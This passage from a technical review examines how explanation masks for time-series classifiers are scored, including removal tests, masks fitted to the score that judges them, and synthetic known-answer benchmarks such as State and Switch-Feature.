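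In the datasets with patterns of different length, the test replaced 30 steps (20% of the input) in class 0 and 60 steps (40%) in class 1, so some of the class difference could come from the amount replaced. The datasets with patterns of different strength don't have this problem, and the two scores disagree in three of those four.

#### Was the known answer right?

The disagreement is evidence against DS only if the networks used the pattern and nothing else. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may legitimately rely on a few points, such as the places where the level changes, instead of the whole window. The networks may also have used the level of background noise, because Baer and colleagues standardised each series, which shrinks the noise more when the pattern is stronger or longer.

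For sine waves of different strength, the standard deviation of the noise outside the pattern is about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. Measured over the 90 steps outside the pattern, that difference would be enough to identify the class about 91% of the time. If a network used this difference, a faithful mask would mark background cells, which would be scored as mistakes against the known answer. In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such datasets, Baer (2026) warns that networks may exploit unintended differences in signal statistics between classes. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether these networks used this one.

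I think the study still shows that DS can't substitute for testing whether a mask locates the pattern. It is weaker evidence that DS misjudges faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on what each network used.

### Could rare deaths explain the intensive-care results?

On the intensive-care task, replacing the top 20% of cells typically leaves between 92% and 99% of predictions unchanged. For many methods the share is about 97.5%, possibly because the network predicts death for only 2.5% of patients and replacing cells with zeros changes only those predictions. Such a class effect would explain why better masks don't lower the share further. If zeros push every prediction towards survival, a mask can lower it further only by changing predictions of survival to death, which the zeros make harder.

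This is an inference, because the published accuracies combine the two classes, but some of the other scores fit it. In the test by Jang and colleagues, Integrated Gradients overturned 2.6% of the predictions, yet the predicted class's probability fell by only 0.001 on average. Every overturned prediction must have lost probability. If those predictions lost 0.2 on average, they contributed about 0.005 to the overall fall, so the other patients' predictions must have become more confident by about 0.004 on average. We would expect this if zeros push predictions towards survival and most patients are already predicted to survive.

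But masking can change predictions of survival, since masking by the signed ranking of the same scores changed far more than 2.5% of the predictions. A class effect might explain why ordinary masks stop at about 97.5%, but that figure isn't a limit for every mask. Counting the changes separately for patients predicted to die and patients predicted to survive would show how much of the result the class effect explains.

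Sridhar and colleagues measure class drift as the KL divergence between how often the network predicts each class before and after random replacement. This measure would be easy to apply to time series, but it is insensitive to the loss of a rare class. If every prediction in a balanced two-class test moves to one class, the divergence is 0.693. If the network predicts death for 2.5% of patients before replacement and for none afterwards, the divergence is only 0.025. For hospital records, a plain table of predictions before and after replacement would be more informative.

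### Reporting the classes separately

The first of Baer and colleagues' three recommendations is to report results for each class, which takes almost no extra work because the test already produces the numbers. This seems clearly right, and also reporting the number of series per class would let readers see how far one class dominates the average.

The second option is to apply the penalty, but the main objection is that it also penalises real differences in the quality of the explanations. In the synthetic study, Integrated Gradients located long pulses much better than short ones on InceptionTime, scoring 0.711 against 0.248. DS with zeros was also higher for long pulses, at 0.538 against 0.021. The penalty reduces the score to 0.021, even though the masks for long pulses were good and those for short pulses were better than random.

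A hospital that needs explanations for both deaths and survivals could reasonably judge a method by its worst class. But this requires a test that can detect a good mask in either class, and the penalty doesn't show whether the test can. Comparing several methods within a class gives some indication. On FordB, all five methods scored close to zero for class 0, so that class provides little evidence about any of them. If one method had scored well there, we would know that the replacement could reveal a good mask, and a low score for another method would count against it.

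Their third recommendation is to test each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. In the four-cell example, this means judging the class 1 series with zeros and the class 0 series with 3s, which gives scores of 0.453 and 0.200, so both correct masks get credit. However, a replacement chosen to favour the other class adds evidence for that class as well as removing evidence for the predicted one. The two removal orders add the same evidence once every cell has been replaced, but they may add different amounts before then, so the researcher should run random masks in each class with the replacement used for that class.

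Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the network unchanged and fit a linear transformation of its class scores, so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones. On chest X-rays, this reduced their measure of class drift from 0.170 to 0.009. They tested the method on images, text and tables of patient data, but not on time series.

In a removal test, the correction could go too far, because it learns to restore the original prediction regardless of why the prediction changed. If the damage removed the evidence for a class, the prediction should change. A network that predicts "healthy" when it finds no sign of disease will predict it more often as signs disappear, and this may be the behaviour a faithful explanation should describe.

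## Masks trained on the quantity that scores them

The fifth premise is that the mask was not optimized for the score. Integrated Gradients meets this premise because it does not search for the cells that would do best in a removal test. Dynamask, ExtrMask and several newer methods fit their masks by replacing cells and measuring the effect on the output, and researchers then score those masks in much the same way.

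### Keeping few cells or removing few cells

Enguehard describes two ways to fit such a mask, using names from earlier image work by Fong and Vedaldi. In the preservation game, the mask keeps as few cells as possible while holding the prediction close to the original. In the deletion game, it removes as few cells as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible. Let m be the mask's scores, with 1 meaning important. Let x_keep be the series with the unmarked cells replaced, and x_drop the series with the marked cells replaced.

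- preservation: minimise λ Σ m + L(F(x), F(x_keep))
- deletion: minimise λ Σ m − L(F(x), F(x_drop))

L measures the mismatch between two predictions, usually as cross-entropy, and λ again weights mask size. Preservation resembles the sufficiency test, while deletion resembles accuracy, CE and comprehensiveness, which all depend on the output after the marked cells are replaced.

The two games can lead to different choices of cells even when the replacement is perfectly clean. The table shows every kind of pair in the toy classifier, whose original probability is 0.881.

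| Pair marked | Probability with the pair replaced | Probability with only the pair kept |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| +3 and a +1 | 0.119 | 0.982 |
| −3 and a +1 | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| +1 and +1 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

Deletion selects the +3 cell and a +1 cell. Preservation selects the two +1 cells, which are the least important in the series, because their contributions add up to the original log-odds of 2. Neither selects the two strongest cells. Signed sufficiency is higher for the deletion mask here because it rewards the rise to 0.982, which the preservation game penalizes.

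Enguehard tried both the preservation and deletion games for ExtrMask on the synthetic two-state data. He found the deletion objective hard to optimise because it requires a prediction "far" from the original without specifying how far, so he pulled the prediction towards the network's output for an all-zero series instead. Averaged over thresholds, 88.5% of the cells marked by the preservation version were relevant, compared with 34.6% for the deletion version. A third of all cells in these data are relevant, so the deletion version was hardly more precise than random choice. Its low precision may reflect his substitute objective more than deletion in general.

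### A search for the highest cross-entropy

*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of training on the score. Its mask consists of strips, each covering consecutive time steps of one feature, and gives every cell a value of 0 or 1. On the mortality task, the mask has 35 strips of 2 to 6 hours, which cover 149 cells, or 10% of the record.

A genetic algorithm chooses the strips, starting with 100 random masks on a 10 × 10 grid and running for 100 generations. In each generation, it replaces the cells each mask marks and computes the CE between the old and new predictions. It then combines some masks with neighbours on the grid that score at least as well, swaps strips for new random ones, or shifts strips in time. The final explanation is the mask with the highest CE.

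Lu and colleagues then compared CGS-Mask with eight other methods by replacing each method's top 10% of cells and computing CE. This test makes the same measurement as the search, on the same patient, except that the search uses the probabilities of all classes and the test uses only the predicted class. The table includes two of their other datasets, LSST (simulated astronomical signals) and NATOPS (hand gestures recorded by motion sensors).

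| Method | CE, MIMIC-III | CE, LSST | CE, NATOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGS-Mask | 0.084 | 1.92 | 2.15 |
| CGS-Mask with single cells instead of strips | 0.082 | 1.91 | 2.02 |
| Dynamask | 0.072 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.051 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.035 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| FIT | 0.034 | 1.51 | 1.81 |

For each patient, the search can try about 10,000 masks and keep the best, while Integrated Gradients produces only one. Judging by the second row, the search seems to account for most of the lead. On MIMIC-III, dropping the strips worsens the score by only 0.002, less than the standard deviation of 0.004, and CGS-Mask still scores much better than Integrated Gradients without them.

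The other two measures in this comparison also reward features of CGS-Mask's design. One is mask entropy, which is always zero for CGS-Mask because its scores are all 0 or 1. The other counts how often the scores jump from one hour to the next, and CGS-Mask's 35 strips can produce at most 70 jumps. A survey gives more independent support, since 168 of 254 people ranked CGS-Mask first for showing quickly which regions mattered. But they were judging how easy the mask was to read, which doesn't establish that it is correct.

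Lu and colleagues present the rising CE as evidence that the search converges. On MIMIC-III, the best value rose from 0.003 to 0.125 over the 100 generations. If these figures describe one patient, the network's original confidence was at least 0.9996, because CE can't fall below the entropy of the original prediction, and the best mask lowered that confidence to about 0.88. The optimiser clearly works, but the curve could look the same whether the search was finding the network's evidence or a weakness in how the network handles damaged records.

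### How closely training matches the test

Dynamask's original hospital test matches its training objective nearly as closely. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted those masks by deletion, although Enguehard describes Dynamask as a preservation method. During training, they faded the marked cells towards a moving average that reached 48 hours in each direction. The records were 48 hours long, so this was in effect the patient's own average over the whole stay. The test also used this average as the replacement and measured CE again.

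ExtrMask's training differs more from the tests that score it. The training replaces the unmarked cells with learned values, while CE and comprehensiveness replace the marked cells and don't use those values. However, the training pulls the learned values towards zero, so a sufficiency test that replaces the unmarked cells with zeros comes close to repeating the training.

ExtrMask's lead on CE is therefore better evidence than Dynamask's lead in 2021. Within that lead, the small part that remains when removed values are replaced with averages is better evidence than the much larger part that appears only when they are replaced with zeros.

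The match between Dynamask's training objective and the score could also explain why its lead over Integrated Gradients disappeared in Enguehard's rerun. If he ran the preservation version he describes, the original lead may have come from training on the score. If he ran the deletion version, the optimiser failed to beat Integrated Gradients on the very objective it was optimising, which would be odd. Lu and colleagues found Dynamask ahead again, by 0.072 to 0.051, but they don't say which version they used. Running both versions on one network would show how much the training objective contributes.

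### High scores without an explanation

An optimised mask can score well by selecting cells that change the network's output when replaced, even though the original prediction did not depend on them. Suppose a network's log-odds of survival for a patient are 4, with lactate contributing 3, a constant contributing 1 and blood pressure contributing nothing. The patient's blood pressure is 190 over 125, and the replacement value for the upper reading is the population average of 120. Replacing only the upper reading gives 120 over 125, which is physically impossible. No such record appeared in training, and the network's output for it happens to be −6.

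Replacing lactate lowers the predicted probability of survival from 0.982 to 0.731. Replacing the upper blood pressure reading lowers it to 0.002, so a deletion search will mark blood pressure. There are more than 10^200 ways to choose 149 of the 1,488 cells, and a search has a good chance of finding a few that happen to cause such large drops. Subtracting the score of random masks doesn't help much, because this removes only the average effect of damage, while the search selects for the largest effect.

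Preservation has a different weakness, because the shape of the mask can create evidence. Suppose a network starts at log-odds of −2 for "worsening", adds 4 if the last white-cell count is high, and adds 4 if temperature ever jumps upwards within an hour. The patient has a high last count and a steady fever, so the log-odds are 2. Keeping only the last white-cell count and replacing everything else with zeros leaves them at 2. Keeping only the last temperature reading does the same, because the zeros before it turn a steady fever into a sudden jump. Both masks mark one cell and preserve the prediction exactly, so the objective gives them the same score.

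The problem is worse when one network learns to choose the cells and another learns to predict from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that the selector can encode the class in its choice of cells. Because it sees the whole input, it can keep a pixel in one position for a handwritten 3 and in another for a 7, and the predictor can learn to identify the digit from the position. The digit could still be predicted with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel, so that pixel would count as an excellent explanation if judged by sufficiency.

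The proof in that work concerns a selector and a predictor that train together. A mask fitted to a fixed classifier is less exposed because the classifier did not train with the mask and so could not learn a code, although the fever example shows that it can still respond to the mask's edges. Enguehard saw a related danger in his own design, where a network free to rewrite the whole series could compress the information into a small region and mark the rest as unimportant. He therefore kept a separate mask, which leaves the cells it marks as important at their original values. His replacement network still reads the whole series, so it could pass information through the cells it fills. Filling those cells with zeros or averages during testing removes that channel.

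### If the measure is sound

Training a mask on the score used to judge it is sensible if that score really measures the quality of an explanation. Zhou and Shah (2022) make this argument in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They ask why researchers design a method on some other principle and then judge it by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, when they could optimise those two scores directly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also treats finding an explanation as a search for the best values of these scores.

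Zhou and Shah tested the idea on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It tries to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over the whole ranking.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
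|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

They worried that the search might exploit the measure or the network. They report that the search also did well on average on several other scores and was competitive on tests with a known answer, and that they found no strong evidence that it exploited the network.

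This is reassuring for short texts, but it may not carry over to hospital records. The sentences average 19 words, which gives 524,288 possible subsets, far fewer than for a hospital record, so a search is less likely to find one that scores well by accident. LIME, which doesn't optimise the target, also closes 90% of the gap between the random score and the searched one. The search therefore modestly improved on an explanation that other reasoning already supported. Lu and colleagues report no random masks, so the same comparison isn't possible for CGS-Mask.

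Optimising can even help when the record repeats information. In the earlier lactate example, a deletion search can find that all 12 copies of the reading matter together, although the score doesn't change until the last copy is marked. A preservation search would mark one copy and leave out the other 11, because one copy is enough.

But the reply holds only if the other premises hold. A flawed replacement adds error to every method's score, and optimising a mask on that score favours the errors that improve it. The class effect causes a similar problem for preservation. If a series of zeros already gives the predicted class with high confidence, a mask can preserve the prediction well without marking any cells. Its ranking of the cells would then depend on how ties are broken, even if some cells were very important to the original prediction.

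### Testing on something the training did not use

Researchers test a classifier on examples it wasn't trained on. A mask fitted to one patient's record has no second record to be tested on, but researchers can hold out replacement values instead. They could fill removed cells with readings from one group of patients when fitting the mask and from a different group when scoring it. This would catch a mask that exploits particular replacement values, but not the blood pressure mask, because most patients' upper readings would be below 125.

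Using a different kind of replacement is a stricter check. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks to 100 synthetic series, using a blur, a local average or an average of past values as the replacement. The resulting masks agreed on 80% to 85% of cells. If each mask marked about a third of the cells, 22% to 30% of the marked cells changed when the replacement did. All three replacements average nearby values, so zeros would have been a harder test.

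A second measure helps if it is computed on different altered records. Adding comprehensiveness to CE helps little, since both are computed by replacing the marked cells in the same way. A deletion mask should be tested for sufficiency, and a preservation mask for comprehensiveness. The table reports these tests for the two examples above.

| Example | Cell marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
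|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | lactate (correct) | 0.251 | 0 |
| Survival | upper blood pressure | 0.980 | 0.251 |
| Worsening | last white-cell count (correct) | 0.762 | 0 |
| Worsening | last temperature | 0 | 0 |

In both examples, the score that the search did not use shows that the mask is wrong. A search that optimises both scores at once, like Zhou and Shah's, leaves neither available for this check. In the survival example, a search on their combined target would still select blood pressure, by 0.729 to 0.251.

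For masks that encode the prediction, *Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on inputs with randomly chosen parts hidden. Random masks carry no information about the class, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the class from a mask's shape and has to rely on the values that remain. To measure faithfulness, it should be trained to reproduce the explained network's outputs instead of the true labels. Even then, it is a separate model with the same limits as the fine-tuned network in F-Fidelity. It can also give a decent score to a mask that encodes the class but happens to keep a few informative cells.

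A check that takes less compute is to run the search again, excluding every cell in the first mask. If the second mask scores almost as high, the record may contain the same evidence twice, or the network may be easy to disturb in many places. Either way, the high score gives little reason to prefer the first mask.

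## Checks against data with a known answer

Researchers can also train a network on synthetic series, where they know which cells set the label, and check whether a mask marks those cells. This check replaces no values, so it avoids the problems of replacement, cancellation and removal order, but it still depends on the network having learned to use those cells.

Two datasets from the 2020 work by Tonekaboni and colleagues became standard. Both use a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the one before.

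The State data are the 600-cell series from the earlier comparison of mask sizes. The three features average 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5 in state 0, and −0.1, −0.4 and −1.5 in state 1, with a variance of 0.8. At every step, the label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the second feature in state 0 and the third feature in state 1. The known answer at each step is therefore the one cell, out of three, that supplies x.

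Each series in the Switch-Feature data has 100 steps and three features, which change smoothly over time. The series switches between three states, which last 20 steps on average, and a different feature determines the label in each state. Only one feature determines the label at each step, so the known answer is 100 of the 300 cells.

### Precision and recall areas

Crabbé and van der Schaar compare a mask with the known answer by rescaling its scores to run from 0 to 1 and marking every cell that scores at least τ. Precision P(τ) is the share of marked cells that are relevant, and recall R(τ) is the share of relevant cells that the mask marks. Averaging over all thresholds gives the area under precision (AUP) and the area under recall (AUR):

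AUP = ∫ P(τ) dτ and AUR = ∫ R(τ) dτ, with τ from 0 to 1

Higher is better for both. AUR is the average score of the relevant cells, because a relevant cell with a score of 0.3 counts as found at 30% of the thresholds. It therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

Suppose a model sums the squares of four cells, which hold 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and ignores six others. The four cells contribute 9, 4, 1 and 0.25 to the output. The table compares three masks, and its last column shows how far the output falls when zeros replace the two cells each mask ranks highest.

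| Mask | Scores of the four relevant cells | Scores of the other six | AUP | AUR | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contributions, rescaled | 1, 0.44, 0.11, 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 13 |
| Flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.1 on average |
| Mostly wrong | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 9 |

The exact mask ranks every relevant cell above every irrelevant one, yet its AUR is only 0.40 because one contribution is much larger than the others. The mostly wrong mask ranks irrelevant cells second to seventh but still has an AUP of 0.91, because it marks those cells only at thresholds up to 0.1. Rescaling can distort these areas further, and may have done so on State, where Integrated Gradients appeared to mark 87% of the cells and Dynamask 32%.

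The area under the precision–recall curve depends only on how the mask ranks the cells, so it avoids this problem. On the State dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar report 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for Integrated Gradients.

### A mask that ignores the network

State has a shortcut that makes these figures less impressive. In three of the papers, the printed probability of moving to state 1 is 0.9 from either state, so the third feature sets the label at about 90% of the steps.

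A mask that marks the third feature at every step of every series, without using the network, would score about 0.90 on both AUP and AUR. In their own papers, ExtrMask scores 0.885 and 0.781, and ContraLSP scores 0.90 and 0.81. The fixed mask's area under the precision–recall curve would be about 0.84, almost the same as Dynamask's 0.85. If the researchers' code uses the printed probabilities, a high score on State is weak evidence that a method can follow the hidden state from one step to the next.

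Switch-Feature is a better test. In the long run, no feature determines the label more than about 38% of the time, so a mask that marks the same feature at every time step would fail.

### Where the two kinds of score disagree

Jang and colleagues computed AUP, AUR and CPD for eleven methods on Switch-Feature, removing 10% of the cells for CPD. The table shows eight of the methods.

| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
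|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.191 | 0.902 | 0.374 |
| ExtrMask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| FIT | 0.106 | 0.522 | 0.437 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

ExtrMask clearly beats TIMING on both known-answer scores, but TIMING's CPD is 0.034 higher. That difference is about nine times its standard error if the two CPDs are independent. The four methods with the highest AUR have the four lowest CPDs.

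CPD and AUP agree better, with a correlation of 0.91 over the eleven methods, but that comes almost entirely from Dynamask and FIT, which do badly on both. Without those two, the correlation is −0.35. On this dataset, CPD identifies very imprecise masks but doesn't rank the remaining methods by precision.

One explanation is that ExtrMask finds the cells that matter and CPD scores it too low, because of the order of removal, the replacement value or another fault described earlier. The other is that the network doesn't rely on the cells that generated the labels. In that case, TIMING could be more faithful to the network even though it agrees less with the generating rule. Jang and colleagues favour the second explanation, and write that ExtrMask and ContraLSP estimate the true cells well but do worse at explaining the model.

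But the scores could also disagree when both work as intended. The CPD test removes only 30 cells, so CPD depends on which cells rank first, while AUR depends on the scores of all 100 cells in the known answer. In the example with four squares, the exact mask also has a lower AUR than the flat mask but causes a larger fall. This could explain much of the difference between TIMING and ExtrMask in AUR and CPD, though not ExtrMask's higher AUP.

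A useful check would be to replace each mask's top 100 cells at once and measure the final shift. If two masks both rank the 100 relevant cells first, their shifts must be equal, whatever the order within the 100. Any remaining difference would have to come from irrelevant cells that one of them included.

### What the network needs to know

A network may well use more than the generating cells. In Switch-Feature, the relevant feature averages 0.8, −1.0 and 0.8 in the three states, so the label is 1 with a probability of about 0.69, 0.27 and 0.69. Within a state, the feature's variance is only 0.1, so the probability typically shifts by about 0.07. A network can therefore predict the label almost as well by recognising the middle state as by using the feature's exact value.

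Other cells also help the network infer the state, because the three features have different averages in each state. A state usually lasts many steps, so earlier readings carry information too. A faithful mask for such a network should mark some of those cells, but they would count as mistakes when compared with the known answer.

State has the same difficulty even for the best possible predictor, which knows the generating rule but can't see the hidden state. Suppose the current state is 0 and the three features are 0, 0.8 and 0.5. The label then depends only on the second feature, but the predictor has to infer the state from the features. It gives the label 1 a probability of 0.669. Replacing the second feature with zero lowers this to 0.594, but replacing the supposedly irrelevant third feature with zero instead lowers it more, to 0.574.

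This isn't true of every step. If the second feature is at its state 0 average of 1.6, replacing it lowers the probability by 0.23, while replacing the third lowers it by only 0.05. So the known answer is a reasonable guide to the most important cell in clear cases, but the other cells also have an effect.

The disagreement occurs on other datasets too. In 2025, Baer and colleagues found that removal scores and known patterns often favoured different classes, and they couldn't be sure that their networks used the whole pattern.

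### A model whose computation is known

Replacing the trained network with a formula removes the doubt about which inputs the model uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this with a "white-box" regressor. At each relevant time step, it outputs the sum of the squares of the relevant features, and at all other steps it outputs zero.

Each series had 50 steps and 50 features. In the "rare feature" test, five features mattered during 25 steps, and in the "rare time" test, 25 features mattered during five steps. In both tests, 125 of the 2,500 cells mattered. Each test was run ten times.

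| Method | Rare feature, AUP | Rare feature, AUR | Rare time, AUP | Rare time, AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Feature Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Feature Permutation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Feature Permutation shuffles a feature's values between series, and Shapley Value Sampling estimates Shapley values from random removal orders.

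The formula suggests that Integrated Gradients' AUR of 0.14 is close to what exact contributions would score. A relevant cell holding x contributes exactly x², and Integrated Gradients with a path from zero gives it that score, so a relevant cell with a value near zero should get a score near zero. For 125 values from a normal distribution, the average square is about 13% of the largest, so a perfect set of contributions would have an AUR of about 0.13. Crabbé and van der Schaar interpret the results differently and conclude that Dynamask identifies a much larger share of the relevant cells.

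We should therefore expect the low AUR from a correct answer. The top 125 cells by exact contribution are all relevant. Dynamask has a higher AUR because it gives relevant cells more uniform scores, which may make a mask easier to read but doesn't make it more faithful.

Liu and colleagues later repeated the rare time test and reported an AUR of 0.13 for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for Dynamask, 0.88 for ExtrMask and 0.97 for ContraLSP. In a harder version, with two groups of series that had different relevant cells and formulas, Dynamask fell to 0.51, ExtrMask to 0.83 and ContraLSP to 0.94. These drops suggest that the second group is harder for the trained masks, but ContraLSP's lead over Integrated Gradients still comes from a score that penalises exact contributions.

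The formula also shows that replacing a relevant cell with zero lowers the total output by x², so ranking the cells by x² gives the largest possible prediction shift for any number of cells. A prediction-shift score would therefore put Integrated Gradients first, while AUR puts it last. Neither of the two explanations for the Switch-Feature results applies here, because we know which cells the model uses and each replacement removes exactly one contribution. The scores disagree because the shift score measures the size of the effects, while AUR penalizes differences in score among the relevant cells.

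For Switch-Feature, the equivalent experiment would replace the trained network with the generating formula and supply the true state at each step. If TIMING still had a higher CPD than ExtrMask, the cause couldn't be that the network had learned a different rule.

A formula without memory can't show how well these methods explain recurrent networks. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) reported poor results on such networks. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite this evidence and suggest that general-purpose methods fail because they treat every time step as a separate feature and ignore its context. They also chose the rare feature and rare time tests because such cases had proved difficult in that benchmark.

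Later results on State weaken the general conclusion. Integrated Gradients was far more precise on a recurrent network when Enguehard reran the 2021 test. General-purpose methods may still fail on tasks that require a long memory, but State doesn't test this, because every label depends on features from the same step.

### The ExtrMask figures

Results for some trained masks vary far more between papers than results for other methods do. The table gives AUP, then AUR, on State.

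| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | Liu and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.57, 0.20 | 0.920, 0.454 | 0.93, 0.35 | 0.926, 0.359 |
| LIME | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.932, 0.438 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.944, 0.333 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.866, 0.393 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.882, 0.303 |
| FIT | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.421, 0.549 | 0.45, 0.59 | 0.483, 0.607 |
| Dynamask | 0.88, 0.70 | 0.711, 0.763 | 0.36, 0.79 | 0.335, 0.506 |
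| ExtrMask | – | 0.885, 0.781 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.557, 0.012 |

ExtrMask's AUR of 0.012 in the last column means the relevant cells had an average score of 0.012, so the masks gave them almost no weight. The standard error over five runs is only 0.001, which suggests the method failed in every run. A misprint seems unlikely, because the AUP also fell and ExtrMask's CPD on State was 0.055, compared with 0.163 for LIME. Shrinking all the scores would have left their order and the CPD unchanged, so a difference in scaling can't explain the result by itself.

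The data, the trained network and the calculation of the scores are also unlikely causes. Scores for the first four methods in the table, and for GradientSHAP and augmented occlusion, differ by less than 0.04 between the last two papers. ExtrMask also worked on Switch-Feature, where Jang and colleagues report scores of 0.978 and 0.745 for it, at least as good as the 0.97 and 0.65 that Liu and colleagues report.

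The remaining possible explanation is how ExtrMask was fitted on State. Enguehard found that ExtrMask's AUR ranged from 0.08 to 0.91 depending on the weights of its two penalties, one on the mask's size and one on the learned replacement values. No published combination of weights matches the scores of 0.557 and 0.012, so the penalties are only a plausible cause. Rerunning the released code with both weights set to 1, as in the original experiment, would test this.

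The State result shouldn't count against ExtrMask as a method until someone explains the failure, but it is slight evidence in favour of CPD, which gave a low score to masks that also scored badly against the known answer. The State results of Jang and colleagues also cover GradientSHAP and augmented occlusion. With these added to the six methods in the table above, CPD and AUP rank all eight in the same order except that FIT and ExtrMask are swapped.

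Dynamask's AUP fell just as far, from 0.88 to 0.711 and then to about 0.35, close to the 0.33 expected from marking cells at random. Faults that Enguehard reported in the original code may explain the first fall, but the second came after that report. Liu and colleagues say they used the settings in the authors' code. A new method's lead over Dynamask in the later papers therefore means little unless a rerun reproduces one of the earlier figures.

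### Choosing a setting without the answer

The choice of score can also affect a method's design, as the penalty weights show. Enguehard varied ExtrMask's weight on mask size for both State and the intensive-care task, keeping the weight on the replacement values at 1 throughout this table. For the intensive-care task, he replaced the top 20% of cells with zeros.

| Weight on mask size | State, AUP | State, AUR | Hospital, CE | Hospital, predictions kept |
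|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.534 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.491 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.284 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.191 | 0.957 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.261 | 0.960 |

The hospital scores are best at a weight of 0.01, while precision on State is best at 1. Enguehard noticed the conflict and advised careful evaluation when using low weights. The two tasks may need different settings, since the hospital records have more cells and a single label per patient. But the higher CE could also come from masks that disturb the network without identifying the inputs it used.

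Liu and colleagues also vary the weight of ContraLSP's size penalty, from 2.0 on State and 1.0 on Switch-Feature to 0.005 on the hospital records. The hospital records have no known answer to guide this choice. Choosing the weight by CE would tune the method on the score later used to evaluate it, even if the mask's objective were different.

Computing CE on State at every weight would distinguish between these explanations. If CE were also best at 0.01 on State, the better score would go to a setting that is much less precise when measured against the known answer. If CE were best at 1, the difference would more likely come from the hospital data.
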